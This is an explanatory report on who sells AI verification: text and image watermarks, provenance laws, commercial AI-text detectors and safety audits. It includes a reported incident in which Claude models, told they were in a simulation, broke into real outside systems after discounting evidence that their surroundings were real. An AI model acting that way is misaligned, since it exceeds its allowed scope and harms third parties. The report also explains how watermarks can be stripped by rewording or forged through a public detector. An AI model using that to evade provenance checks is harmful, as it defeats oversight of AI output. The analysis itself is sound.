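# Who Sells the Checks on AI: Market Incentives in Detection, Provenance and Safety Certification

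## What is being sold when AI is verified, and who pays

Verifying AI means checking where its output came from, whether that output is correct, or how an AI system behaves, so that someone else can rely on the result. Many of those who do the checking have something to sell. Developers such as OpenAI and Google check the output of their own systems, software firms sell detection tools to universities, and auditors examine AI systems for a fee, usually paid by the developer. Governments also run tests. The checker's commercial interests matter because the people who rely on a check can rarely repeat it themselves.

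### Origin, correctness and behavior

Someone who doubts a photograph online can upload it to the Gemini app and ask "Was this created with Google AI?", as Google's *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* suggests. The app looks for SynthID, Google's watermark, which is a hidden statistical pattern that the image generator places in a picture and a matching detector can find. A developer can also attach Content Credentials, signed metadata that records a file's origin and edits under an industry standard known as C2PA. Watermarks and Content Credentials both supply provenance, meaning recorded evidence of where content came from and how it changed, and both need the developer's cooperation. *Detecting AI fingerprints* (Srinivasan, 2024) compares them with two other methods, a database of everything a model has produced and software that examines finished content for traits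 typical of machine-made work. Such software needs no help from the developer, so independent firms can sell it.

Most of the free checkers cover only their owner's products. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026) compared the tools that Google, OpenAI, Meta, TikTok and Nvidia offered by the summer of 2026, and only Nvidia's, which handles only video, was meant to check content from any generator. A journalist who gets no result from OpenAI's checker therefore learns nothing about whether an image came from Google's generator. The journalist also learns little about whether it came from OpenAI's, because screenshots and conversions can strip the metadata and heavy cropping can destroy the watermark. A positive result does not mean that the content is true, and OpenAI warns that its signals do not confirm accuracy or correct context.

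Checking accuracy is a separate product. Suppose a firm has an AI system write a market report and asks a reviewer to check the facts before the report goes to a client. The reviewer will rarely have time to check every claim. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) models this with a text of 40 claims, 2 of them false, and a reviewer who checks 5 at random. The text passes if both false claims are among the 35 the reviewer skips, which has a probability of 35/40 × 34/39, or about 76%. If the client initially thought the report was equally likely to contain no false claims or two, a pass should raise their confidence that it is sound from 50% to only about 57%. The reviewer would have to check 27 of the 40 claims to cut the chance of a wrongful pass to 10%. A client told only that the report was "checked" cannot know how many claims the reviewer checked.

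Checks on behavior examine what an AI system does in use. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, gives an everyday example in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, an article from Fathom, an organization that promotes independent assurance of AI. A carmaker adds an AI assistant to help drivers navigate and worries that it will distract them. No ready-made test covers that risk, so the evaluator has to invent one. The result also soon becomes unreliable, because the same input can produce different outputs and an update can change the system after it has passed. The most powerful systems carry greater risks, including misuse for cyberattacks and theft of the model itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that outsiders can assess such risks properly only with deep access to the developer's private information. The paper also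 uses "verification" more narrowly, for confirming a specific claim, and "assessment" for the wider activity.

### Why the seller's incentives matter

Economists sort goods by when the buyer learns their quality. In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) give the examples of clothes, which a shopper can inspect before paying, and wine, which a shopper can judge after drinking it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added the credence good, a good or service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. Car repair is the standard case, because the owner can see that the car runs again but cannot tell whether it needed the new part. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, attribute the problem to the seller's greater expertise and to the same seller both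 diagnosing and repairing, since doing the two together is cheaper. Darby and Karni concluded that sellers in such markets tend to prescribe more than the customer needs, even under competition. As evidence from medicine, Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a physician's relative.

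*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) describes a related problem, in which the seller knows the quality of a good but the buyer cannot see it before the sale. In its used-car example, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and each car is worth its quality to its owner and one and a half times that to a buyer. At any price *p*, only owners who value their cars at less than *p* will sell, so the average car on offer has quality *p*/2. That car is worth only three quarters of *p* to a buyer, so nobody buys. The bad cars drive the good ones out of the market, even though every car is worth more to buyers than to its owner.

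AI verification has both problems. A university that receives a report calling an essay machine-written usually cannot check whether the report is right. A year without incidents after a safety audit may be due to luck rather than the quality of the audit. Shea Brown, who heads the audit firm BABL AI, told Fathom that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate". Brown would like an accreditation scheme for firms such as his own, so he has a stake in this claim, but it fits what the theory predicts. If a careful test and a cursory one lead to the same certificate, and the cursory one costs less, the careful tester will struggle to charge enough to stay in business.

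The problem is worse in some cases than in others. A university can measure a detector's error rate by running it on essays whose authors it knows, though it still can't confirm who wrote a particular disputed essay. A client may discover a false claim in a market report after acting on it. Audits of behavior look like the hardest case, because the failures that matter most are rare and the developer often holds the evidence.

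Markets have found ways to cope with hidden quality. Akerlof names guarantees, brand names and licensing, and Dulleck and Kerschbamer add separating doctors from pharmacies, so that doctors don't profit from prescribing. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, experts have reason to be honest without special institutions if three conditions hold: customers are alike, going elsewhere after the diagnosis is wasteful, and customers can either verify what the expert did or hold the expert liable for doing too little. In Chiu and Karni's model, where customers differ in the cost of getting a second opinion, no equilibrium is free of fraud. Much AI auditing fails the third condition. Brundage and colleagues report that developers and evaluators almost always work under confidential contracts, and that published results often leave out critical details of method. Fathom finds that liability for harm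 is almost entirely unsettled when a system passes an evaluation and then fails.

### Four roles in every check

Every check has a subject, whose work or system is examined; a checker; a payer, who usually also chooses the checker; and someone who relies on the result. At a garage, the car's owner pays the bill and lives with the result, but AI verification usually splits these roles between parties with different interests.

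| Check | Subject | Checker | Payer | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's own detector | Content from the developer's tools, and whoever posted it | The developer | The developer | Journalists, the public |
| A detector bought by a university | Students | A detection company | The university | Teachers, disciplinary boards |
| A hired safety auditor | The developer | The auditor | Usually the developer | Customers, investors, regulators, the public |
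| An insurer's inspection | A developer or business seeking cover | The insurer, or an auditor it appoints | The insurer, which can pass on the cost in premiums | The insurer |
| A government test | The developer | A public institute | Taxpayers | Government, the developer, and the public if results come out |

Someone also pays for free checks, and whoever pays sets the terms. OpenAI charges nothing for its provenance checks, and anyone can submit images, audio files and PDFs on its public page. Access to its text detector, however, requires an application. OpenAI considers applications from research, academic and similar institutions, and a company that wants to screen documents for its own business is not eligible.

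In the university's case, the student being checked has the least say. Turnitin, the largest name in plagiarism software, licenses its products to more than 16,000 institutions with over 71 million students, according to Undark (2025). The California State University system spent more than $1.1 million on Turnitin in 2025, of which CalMatters (2025) attributes $163,000 to the AI detector. Students did not choose the software and cannot take their essays to a rival. Universities can end their contracts, and *More U.K. Universities End Turnitin Contracts as Concerns Mount* (Luckhurst, 2026) reports that Newcastle and Westminster have followed Southampton in deciding not to renew. The vendor therefore has a strong incentive to satisfy the university, and will look after students only as far as the university insists.

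The insurer's row differs from the others because the insurer both pays for the check and relies on it. An insurer that misjudges a risk pays the claims, so it wants an accurate inspection. For the leading AI developers, insurer-funded inspection is still mostly a proposal, which Brundage and colleagues list among several ways to fund audits without the developer's money. Developers do not pay for government testing, but they keep some leverage because they take part in most outside evaluations voluntarily. Still, Brundage and colleagues note that British and American government testers found safety problems that developers then addressed before release.

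### Conflicts, lock-in and false alarms

A verifier has a conflict of interest when it gains from reporting something other than what it found. A developer that tests its own model before a launch has this conflict, since a bad result delays the launch. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. The conflict remains if the developer selects and pays an outside verifier, an arrangement known as developer-pays. Borrowers likewise pay credit rating agencies to rate their debt. An auditor that hopes for next year's contract may resolve every doubt in the client's favor without noticing. Even an evaluator that takes no fee may soften its conclusions if it needs the developer's permission to access the next model.

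Lock-in is the difficulty of leaving a supplier, which lets that supplier charge more or provide worse service. A campus that has built its assignments, staff training and misconduct procedures around one detector would have to redo all of that to switch. Turnitin's pricing shows how a vendor might try to create lock-in. Alvarado (2024) told staff at San Francisco State University in *Discontinuation of TurnItIn AI detection tool availability* that the company had turned on AI detection for all its customers in February 2023 at no extra charge, then announced during contract talks that the feature would become a paid add-on from June 2024. San Francisco State dropped the feature, so the lock-in there was weak. Other universities have made longer commitments. The Markup (2025) found that the University of California, Berkeley, was in the middle of a ten-year, $1.2 million contract with Turnitin.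 With watermarks, the equivalent worry is poor interoperability, meaning that one company's detection tools may not recognize content that another company has marked.

The false positive rate is the share of human-made items that a detector wrongly labels as AI-made. Even a small rate produces many errors when a detector checks many items. Washington State University ran nearly 150,000 assignments through its detector in one term, and estimated in a memo quoted in Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026) that a 1% rate would have meant almost 1,500 false accusations or near-accusations. That is a slight overestimate, because the rate applies only to work students wrote themselves, and some of them surely used AI.

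How far a teacher should trust a detector's flag depends on how common AI writing is. Suppose a detector catches 60% of AI text and wrongly flags 1% of human text. If AI wrote 100 of 1,000 essays, the detector flags 60 essays correctly and 9 wrongly. If AI wrote only 10, it flags 6 correctly and about 10 wrongly, so most of the flagged students are innocent.

A seller can also reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. A detector set to flag only the clearest cases wrongly flags fewer honest writers but misses more AI text, so a vendor that advertises only the more flattering of its false positive and detection rates can mislead even if the figure is accurate. OpenAI publishes both rates for its text watermark. At a false positive rate of 1%, its detector caught 69.0% of marked text in Spanish and 42.2% in Romanian, before the company strengthened the watermark for languages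 where detection was weaker.

### Four positions on who should sell the checks

One camp would leave the work to developers, who know their systems best and can build marks and tests into the product. A second prefers specialist detection companies, which can examine content from any developer and have no AI model of their own to protect. A third would let developers keep hiring their checkers, but only from a government-approved list of licensed private verifiers. A fourth distrusts developer money altogether and wants insurers, buyers or public bodies to pay. The camps disagree about whether fear of losing its reputation keeps a paid checker honest, and whether auditors report differently when the audited firm has not chosen them. They also disagree about whether a company's own checkers share the errors of its AI, and whether bundling a check with a product makes customers too dependent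 to leave.

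## The case for developers checking their own AI

A developer checking whether its own system wrote a text has evidence that no one else has. It holds the secret key to any watermark in the text. If it keeps logs of past conversations, it can search them for a matching passage. It also has the model, so it can work out where in the text there were several plausible next words and where there was almost no alternative. An outside firm has only the finished text and must judge from the style.

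Developers can also add this check with little effect on speed, price or user ratings. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in August 2026 that it would watermark their text. *How Claude’s text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a negligible effect on speed and no change in price. Google DeepMind, which developed the technique, had earlier served a watermarked model to some Gemini users and found no statistically significant difference in the rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Both companies were measuring their own products, though Google's ratings came from users.

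OpenAI's experience suggests that having the watermark key matters more for detection than general knowledge of the model. The company once offered a classifier that tried to detect AI-written text without a watermark, but shelved it in 2023 because of its low accuracy, according to Information Age's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text*. Without a watermark, OpenAI was in much the same position as an outside detection firm.

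### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a way of loading the draw:

1. The generator combines a secret key with the last few tokens to seed a random number generator.
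2. The random numbers split the vocabulary into a "green" list, which contains a fraction γ of all tokens, and a "red" list with the rest. The split changes at every step.
3. The generator adds a fixed bonus, δ, to the score of every green token and then draws as usual.
4. The detector, which has the same key, rebuilds the green list at each position and counts how many of the text's tokens are on it.

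A bonus of 2 multiplies the odds of a green token by about 7.4. If two words are equally likely and only one is green, the model now picks the green one 88% of the time. A red word that had a 99% chance of being picked still comes up at least 93% of the time, so the bonus rarely forces a bad choice. Words this predictable carry very little of the watermark, so detection works worse on mathematics and code, where they are more common, than on essays.

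Someone who writes without the key will land on green tokens about as often as chance predicts. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the test. For a text of T tokens, of which g are green, the detector computes

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

which is the number of standard deviations by which the green count exceeds its expected value. Take a text of 200 tokens, with half the vocabulary green at each step. Chance predicts 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. If the detector finds 130, then z = 30/7.1, or about 4.2. Text written without the key would score that high less than once in 50,000 times.

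The best technical argument for the developer's own check is that the developer can set the false positive rate mathematically, by choosing how high the z-score must be before the detector reports a watermark. A firm that judges text by its style has to estimate its rate from samples of human writing, and the people whose work it later checks may write differently.

The arithmetic also shows that the method can fail on short or edited passages. With the same 65% share of green tokens, a passage of 50 tokens reaches a z of only 2.1, while one of 400 reaches 6. Replacing a token also weakens the signal from the tokens after it, because each token's color depends on those before it. Suppose someone replaces a random quarter of the 200 tokens. If the green list depends on one preceding token, a token still carries the watermark only if both it and its predecessor are unchanged, which happens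 56% of the time. The expected green count falls from 130 to about 117, roughly the threshold for a 1% false positive rate, so the detector would miss about half of such texts. If the list depends on four preceding tokens, the expected count falls to 107 and the detector will usually miss the watermark.

The watermarks now in commercial use are more refined. Claude's, a version of Google's SynthID-Text, uses the key and the preceding words instead of an ordinary random number generator to choose between similarly likely words, so no word gains an advantage overall. OpenAI's textGrain came out in October 2026. Its first author, Xiang Li, explained it with an example in an interview for China Science Daily, *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (Fan, 2026). A model is equally likely to call today's weather "warm" or "cold". Half of the possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it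 to 30%. Averaged over all keys, the model's word probabilities are unchanged, but any single key produces a bias that its holder can look for.

OpenAI's own figures for textGrain show the same pattern as the arithmetic. At a target false positive rate of 1%, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and 95% of 400-token ones (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). In a separate test on 400-token texts, replacing 10% of the words with synonyms cut detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% cut it to 17%. A student who knows about the watermark can probably remove it in half an hour.

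### Whoever holds the key decides who may test

To anyone without the key, the green list at each step looks like a random half of the model's vocabulary. *VOW* (2026) points out that a developer required to make marked text detectable must therefore also run a service that checks text on request. A newspaper that wants to know whether ChatGPT wrote a leaked memo has to send the memo to OpenAI, which may be the subject of the story, and take OpenAI's word for the answer. *VOW* argues that the person asking should be able to keep the text private and verify the result independently. Schemes with a secret key for writing the mark and a public key for reading it would meet both demands, but they often need hundreds of tokens, too many for a short summary or a snippet of code.

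The developer also decides which text to mark. *Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks* (2024) raises the possibility that a provider could sell unmarked "ghostwriting" to chosen customers while marking everyone else's text. A public detector would let outsiders confirm a positive result, but it would not expose this arrangement, because it would find no watermark in the exempted text.

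Outsiders can do some limited testing without the key. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) describes Gloaguen and colleagues' method for finding out whether a model uses a red-green watermark. The tester gives the model the same word choice after many different contexts and looks for contexts that lower the word's probability regardless of what came earlier. The test works only if the model is uncertain which word to choose, and a model that happens to have its own preferences of this kind will look watermarked when it isn't. Even a clear result shows only that the model marks its text, so a teacher couldn't use it to determine whether a particular essay carries the mark.

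Developers have a security reason, as well as convenience, for keeping watermark detectors private. An attacker with access to a detector can keep changing a text until the watermark disappears, or learn to forge the watermark and make an embarrassing text look like the developer's. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) built both attacks and then tested a compromise in which the provider uses two keys, opens a public detector for one and keeps the other private. Most forgeries that passed the public detector failed a private test on both keys, and the public detector made the watermark only slightly easier to remove. The paper tested its own watermarks on open-weight models, so the results could differ for a commercial system. Still, they weaken the claim that a text detector has to stay closed to work. Under the compromise, the developer remains the final judge of whether a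 disputed text is forged.

### Why OpenAI kept its watermark back

A developer that can easily check its own output may still prefer not to. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that OpenAI had debated for roughly two years whether to release a text watermark it had built, and that the tool had been ready for about a year. "It's just a matter of pressing a button," one person familiar with it told the newspaper, as quoted by OODA Loop. According to internal documents, the method was 99.9% effective when ChatGPT had written enough new text.

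An OpenAI survey from April 2023 also found that people worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one, according to the Journal article quoted in Willison (2024). But when OpenAI surveyed its own users, nearly a third said they would use ChatGPT less if it deployed watermarks and a rival did not. The watermarks would have exposed ChatGPT use by the customers OpenAI relied on for revenue.

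OpenAI gave other reasons in public. BetaNews' *OpenAI is developing a tool* quotes the company as saying that the watermark held up well against light paraphrasing, but that translating the text or rewording it with another model made it "trivial to circumvention by bad actors". OpenAI also worried that the method would affect some groups more than others. The first reason was sound. OpenAI's figures later showed that rewriting easily defeats textGrain too, yet the company released that watermark once European law required one. It is hard to believe that the survey played no part in the earlier delay.

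The user survey describes a collective action problem. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (2026) points out that a provider bears the costs of watermarking while much of the benefit goes to others, and that its users can move to a competitor that doesn't mark its text. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) adds that a company can improve its reputation by announcing a watermark, which gives it a motive to do only enough to support the announcement. Anthropic seems to have had the risk of losing users to competitors in mind when it introduced its own watermark. The reassurances at the top of its announcement include a statement that watermarking "won't be specific to Claude".

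Business customers may give AI developers a reason to check their own output. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) predicts that AI companies will have little motive to produce evidence that their tools made the content people encounter online, but will give corporate clients what they ask for. A company that buys AI services may well want to know how much of its suppliers' or employees' text is machine-written and, unlike a reader of a suspicious news article, it can use its contract to bargain for that information.

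A developer that adopts a watermark must still choose how strong to make it. OpenAI designed textGrain to limit how much the watermark key reduces the model's natural variety, so that the same question can still get different answers. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, proved that this design makes the watermark harder to detect. They consider a text of n tokens in which a share n^−p still carries the watermark after editing and the model departs from its most likely token with probability n^−q. Gumbel-max, an older method in which the key fully determines each token, is detectable in principle when 2p + q is below 1. In its basic form, textGrain is detectable only when 2p + 2q is below 1.

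For example, a model might write 10,000 tokens and give its most likely token a 90% probability at each step, which makes q equal to 0.25. The limit then comes when about 3% of the text still carries the mark under Gumbel-max, and when 10% does under textGrain. These percentages are only a rough guide, because the theorems describe how the limits scale in very long texts.

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee also constructed a toy scheme that preserves as much variety as textGrain and remains detectable in conditions where textGrain does not, so the loss of detectability comes from textGrain's particular construction. OpenAI told customers that textGrain "matched or exceeded" the other approaches it had tested, including SynthID for text, but Rijo found no figures for the comparison in OpenAI's documents. OpenAI's claim is compatible with the proof, which concerns different rival methods and heavily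 edited text. Outsiders improved on the theory of the detector within weeks, which is a point in favor of OpenAI's decision to publish its method. But they can't run their improved detector on real ChatGPT text, because its scores depend on the key.

### What the law changed in 2026

If a developer doesn't mark its product because a rival's is unmarked, a rule that binds all developers should help. Two such rules took effect on August 2, 2026.

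California's AI Transparency Act applies to companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users and are accessible in the state. It was due to start in January, but an amendment delayed it, according to Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025). Each company must offer a free tool that anyone can use to check whether its system created or altered an image, video or audio file. The tool must report any provenance data it finds, accept both uploads and web links, and keep users' personal information only within narrow limits, according to ComplexDiscovery's *California's AI Transparency Act arrives alongside Europe's Article 50*. These duties don't cover text, although the act's definition of an AI system includes those that write it, as TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* notes.

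Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act covers text, with an exception for very short passages. Providers must mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable way and make it detectable. Those with systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply. A voluntary code of practice, dated June 10 according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026), sets out how providers can meet the duty. By Anthropic's count, around 190 organizations had signed some part of it.

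Anthropic and OpenAI both cite the European rules as their reason for marking text, but they have applied them differently. Anthropic marks text from supported Claude models worldwide. It has since extended the mark to many older models, though Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that six of them may not carry it reliably if a customer changes certain settings that control how the model samples words. Anthropic says it marks text worldwide because it does not yet have a durable way to limit the watermark by region. It says it is still evaluating alternatives, so the worldwide coverage may not last.

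OpenAI announced its own plan on October 5, in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026). It chose to watermark eligible ChatGPT and Codex text by default only in the EU, though businesses elsewhere that build on its models can switch the watermark on. An American student's essay will therefore normally carry no ChatGPT watermark, so a clean result from OpenAI's detector doesn't show whether the student used ChatGPT.

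Neither company offers a text detector to the general public. Anthropic's is in private preview, open to groups such as regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and educational organizations, and to selected businesses that need to check their own Claude output to comply with the law. Its free public checker reads the signed metadata in files but does not test text for the watermark. OpenAI's text detector is available only by application, and the company gives "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives" as its reason for keeping it off the public web. That concern is reasonable when a wrong answer could lead to a student losing a degree, but restricting access also lets OpenAI control who can measure the tool's error rate.

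The situation is much better for images and audio, which anyone can submit to OpenAI's public checker. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) reports that at the end of July 2026 the company also released a version that others can build into their own software. It had opened the image checker in May, before either law took effect, so legal deadlines don't fully explain the difference. Marking pictures may carry less commercial risk than marking essays, because fewer people hand in AI-generated pictures as their own homework.

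### Thirteen companies and their detectors

Soon after the two laws took effect, Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, and the human rights group WITNESS looked for the tools. They examined thirteen companies that met California's size threshold, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Adobe, Midjourney, TikTok, and specialists in synthetic voices and video avatars. They left out Anthropic because Claude does not produce photorealistic images or video.

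Seven of the thirteen companies did not appear to have a dedicated public detection tool, which Indicator said seemed to break the law. Indicator and WITNESS ran 243 tests. Only one company had a detector that correctly identified every image made by its own generator.

That is a poor result on what should be an easy test. The developer designs the mark, puts it in the picture and builds the tool that reads it, and nobody expected these tools to recognize a competitor's images. A miss could mean that the generator never marked the image or that the detector failed to find the mark, but the developer is responsible for both. Misses also fit the developer's incentives, because a company whose detector misses one of its own images avoids being linked to a possible fake, and the person who asked will probably never learn of the mistake.

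The test supports only limited conclusions. It took place early, when some companies may have been weeks away from launching a tool, and the search for public tools could have missed one that was badly signposted. WITNESS is also not neutral on the law, having written to the California senator behind SB 1000, a bill on the same act, to support the bill and ask for an amendment (WITNESS, 2026). But it wants detectors that work, and anyone with access to the generators can repeat the tests. Neither organization appears to have published a retest, so it is unclear how many of the seven have since complied.

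The legal duty is less definite than headlines suggest. Indicator reads both laws as requiring a detector that the public can use. It also notes that only the 82 companies that signed the relevant section of the European code have agreed to build one, while the rest must make their content detectable "in some way". Anthropic reads the same code as requiring it to give a list of eligible organizations access to its text detector. If regulators accept that reading, a company can comply fully with European law even though most people who receive its text cannot check it.

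### Safety reports and the FTC inquiry

Developers also run the tests of how their systems behave, keep the records of what went wrong and decide what to publish. As with watermarks, the best argument for relying on them is their access to information. Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's records contained the instructions, the configuration and the models' working, all of which an outside evaluator would have needed to explain what happened. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and called the behavior misaligned, meaning that it departed from what the company intends.

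A developer that only wanted to look good would not have published that, but publishing bad news can also benefit a company. It can explain the cause before anyone else does and earn some credit for candor with customers and regulators. OpenAI's figures on its text watermark are a milder example. The finding that detection falls to 17% after modest editing is unflattering, but it supports OpenAI's case for restricting the detector, and the company can cite it if a university misuses a result.

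Readers can't see how much a developer has left out of its reports. If one company has ten serious incidents in a year and publishes eight, and another has twenty and publishes two, anyone comparing their reports will think the second company is safer. Candor therefore carries a competitive penalty much like the one OpenAI's users threatened over watermarks, and a developer may become unwilling to accept it after a bad year.

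An outside body with the power to demand documents can reduce that penalty. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed in the fall of 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, links the inquiry to scrutiny of security incidents previously unknown to the public. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reported that the agency sent formal demands for documents to Anthropic and OpenAI on October 14.

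Each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), which summarizes Curi's report. The details come from one unnamed person familiar with the matter, who also said the FTC planned to send demands to third-party AI organizations and make executives testify. Later in October, Axios reported that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The demands are a way to gather evidence before possible litigation, not findings that either company broke the law.

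The request for marketing materials matters most for self-reporting because it lets investigators compare what a company told its customers with what its incident records show it knew. Readers of a safety report can't make that comparison. This scrutiny should make developers more careful about claiming that a system is safe, but it could also make their reports vaguer, because a precise claim is easier to disprove than a general one. Developers can't avoid this scrutiny just by publishing less, though, since the FTC has also asked for the incident records.

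## The case for specialist detection companies

A company that sells only detection loses nothing by finding AI text, because its customers pay it to do so. OpenAI, by contrast, risked losing ChatGPT users if it watermarked their text. A detection firm can also check text from any developer's models, including those that people download and run without a watermark. This includes an American student's ChatGPT essay, which OpenAI does not mark by default.

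Outsiders can test most of these products. Anyone with a few hundred essays from before November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, can run them through a commercial detector and count the false alarms. The public can't do that with Anthropic's or OpenAI's text detector.

Specialist tools have revealed AI use that no single developer could have measured, because a developer looking for its own watermark would have found only text from its own models. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran GPTZero, a commercial detector, on 7,462 applications to an American master's program that bans AI writing. In the 2025 cycle, 56% of applicants submitted at least one essay that GPTZero labeled as mainly AI-written. University of Maryland researchers used Pangram, a competing product, on 186,000 American newspaper articles and found AI text in more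 than 9% of them, according to CJR's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026).

### How a classifier learns to recognize AI text

With no watermark to look for, a specialist firm trains a classifier, a model that learns from examples to sort texts into categories. *Interpreting Pangram* (Ronacher, 2026) describes how Pangram makes its examples. The company collects human-written texts and has a language model write a new text on the same topic as each one. Because the topics match, the classifier has to learn differences in the writing itself rather than which subjects AI writes about most. Pangram also has language models edit parts of the human texts, so the classifier learns from mixed texts too.

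*Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) adds that Pangram uses "negative mining", which generally means finding human texts that the classifier gets wrong and training it further on them. Outsiders know less about GPTZero. The same paper describes it as a neural network trained on human and AI text, while the research group Epoch AI describes it as a tool that measures how surprising the word choices are and how much the surprise varies. The product is closed, so a buyer can't easily tell which description is right.

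A classifier gives each text a score, typically between 0 and 1, and flags the text if the score reaches a threshold. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) measured how false alarms and misses change as the threshold rises for several products. Suppose a university used one of them, Originality.ai, on 10,000 human essays and 10,000 essays by the AI model Claude Opus 4, and got the study's error rates. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 would reduce the number of human essays wrongly flagged from 27 to 11, but increase the number of AI essays missed from 2,989 to 4,242. For Pangram, the same change would reduce false alarms from 10 to none and increase misses from 120 to 286.

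A score of 0.7 from one company doesn't mean the same as 0.7 from another, and the vendors don't disclose the thresholds behind their verdicts. Jabarian and Imas therefore suggest that buyers decide what false positive rate they can accept, then compare how much AI text each product misses at that rate. They found that only Pangram met a cap of 0.5% without losing accuracy.

### How accurate the detectors are

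For their main test, Jabarian and Imas took 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020, including news, blogs, reviews, résumés and extracts from novels, and had four AI models write a counterpart to every passage. With the threshold at 0.5, Pangram missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the AI passages, depending on which model wrote them. GPTZero missed 0.3% to 2.9%, and Originality.ai missed 2.7% to 37%. RoBERTa, a free detector trained on the output of a much older model, wrongly flagged 95% of the human passages. The University of Chicago and a Google research program funded the study, and Jabarian and Imas declared no conflicts of interest.

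Several later tests on human text support the same conclusion. Epoch AI used 495 pre-2022 passages by 99 established writers. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) used abstracts of academic articles from 2013 to 2015, and *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) used 200 human texts from a public benchmark. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) had the largest sample, running Pangram on 20,100 web pages from a control period in which AI text should have been negligible. The table shows the share of human texts that each product wrongly flagged.

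| Test | Human texts | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | 1,992 passages | 0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Epoch AI | 495 passages | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |
| Karr and colleagues | 306 abstracts | 0% | 0% | Not tested |
| *Synthetic Sources?* | 200 texts | 0% | 0% | Not tested |
| Isley and colleagues | Admissions essays, 2020–22 | 0–0.1% | 0.1–0.3% | Not tested |
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | 20,100 web pages | 0.01% | Not tested | Not tested |

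Pangram advertises a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, but most of these samples are too small to confirm it. Even with no errors in 1,992 passages, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 660 at 95% confidence. The web-page test is more informative. Pangram flagged 2 of the 20,100 pages, almost exactly the advertised rate, though with only two errors the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 80,000 to 1 in 2,800.

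The results for Originality.ai are less consistent. It rarely flagged human writing as AI in Jabarian and Imas's test, but wrongly flagged 10% of the fiction in Epoch AI's. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), which ranked Pangram first of seven detectors, also found that Originality.ai tended to flag too much human text. Different versions and samples may explain the gap. A university that chose the product based on the 2025 figures may not get the same results now.

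Isley and colleagues also found no sign that international applicants, or those who had to take an English test, had more false positives. That is a big improvement on the earlier results described in Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work?*, in which detectors labeled more than half of the essays by nonnative English students as AI-generated. Performance in other languages is still weaker. In the web study, Pangram caught only 71% of the AI texts in a non-English benchmark.

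Jabarian and Imas found that the most accurate product, Pangram, was also the cheapest, at 2.3 cents for each AI passage caught, compared with 4.2 cents for Originality.ai and 5.8 cents for GPTZero. This is some evidence that careful checkers can compete on price, although an investor-backed start-up can afford to charge too little for a while.

### Imitation, humanizers and editing

Detectors do worse when someone tries to avoid them. Epoch AI gave three AI models five passages by an author and asked for a new piece in the same style. Pangram missed 10% of the imitations, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%, though all three had caught nearly everything the same models wrote from a basic prompt. Scientific writing was the hardest to detect. Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific passages in which Google's Gemini imitated an author.

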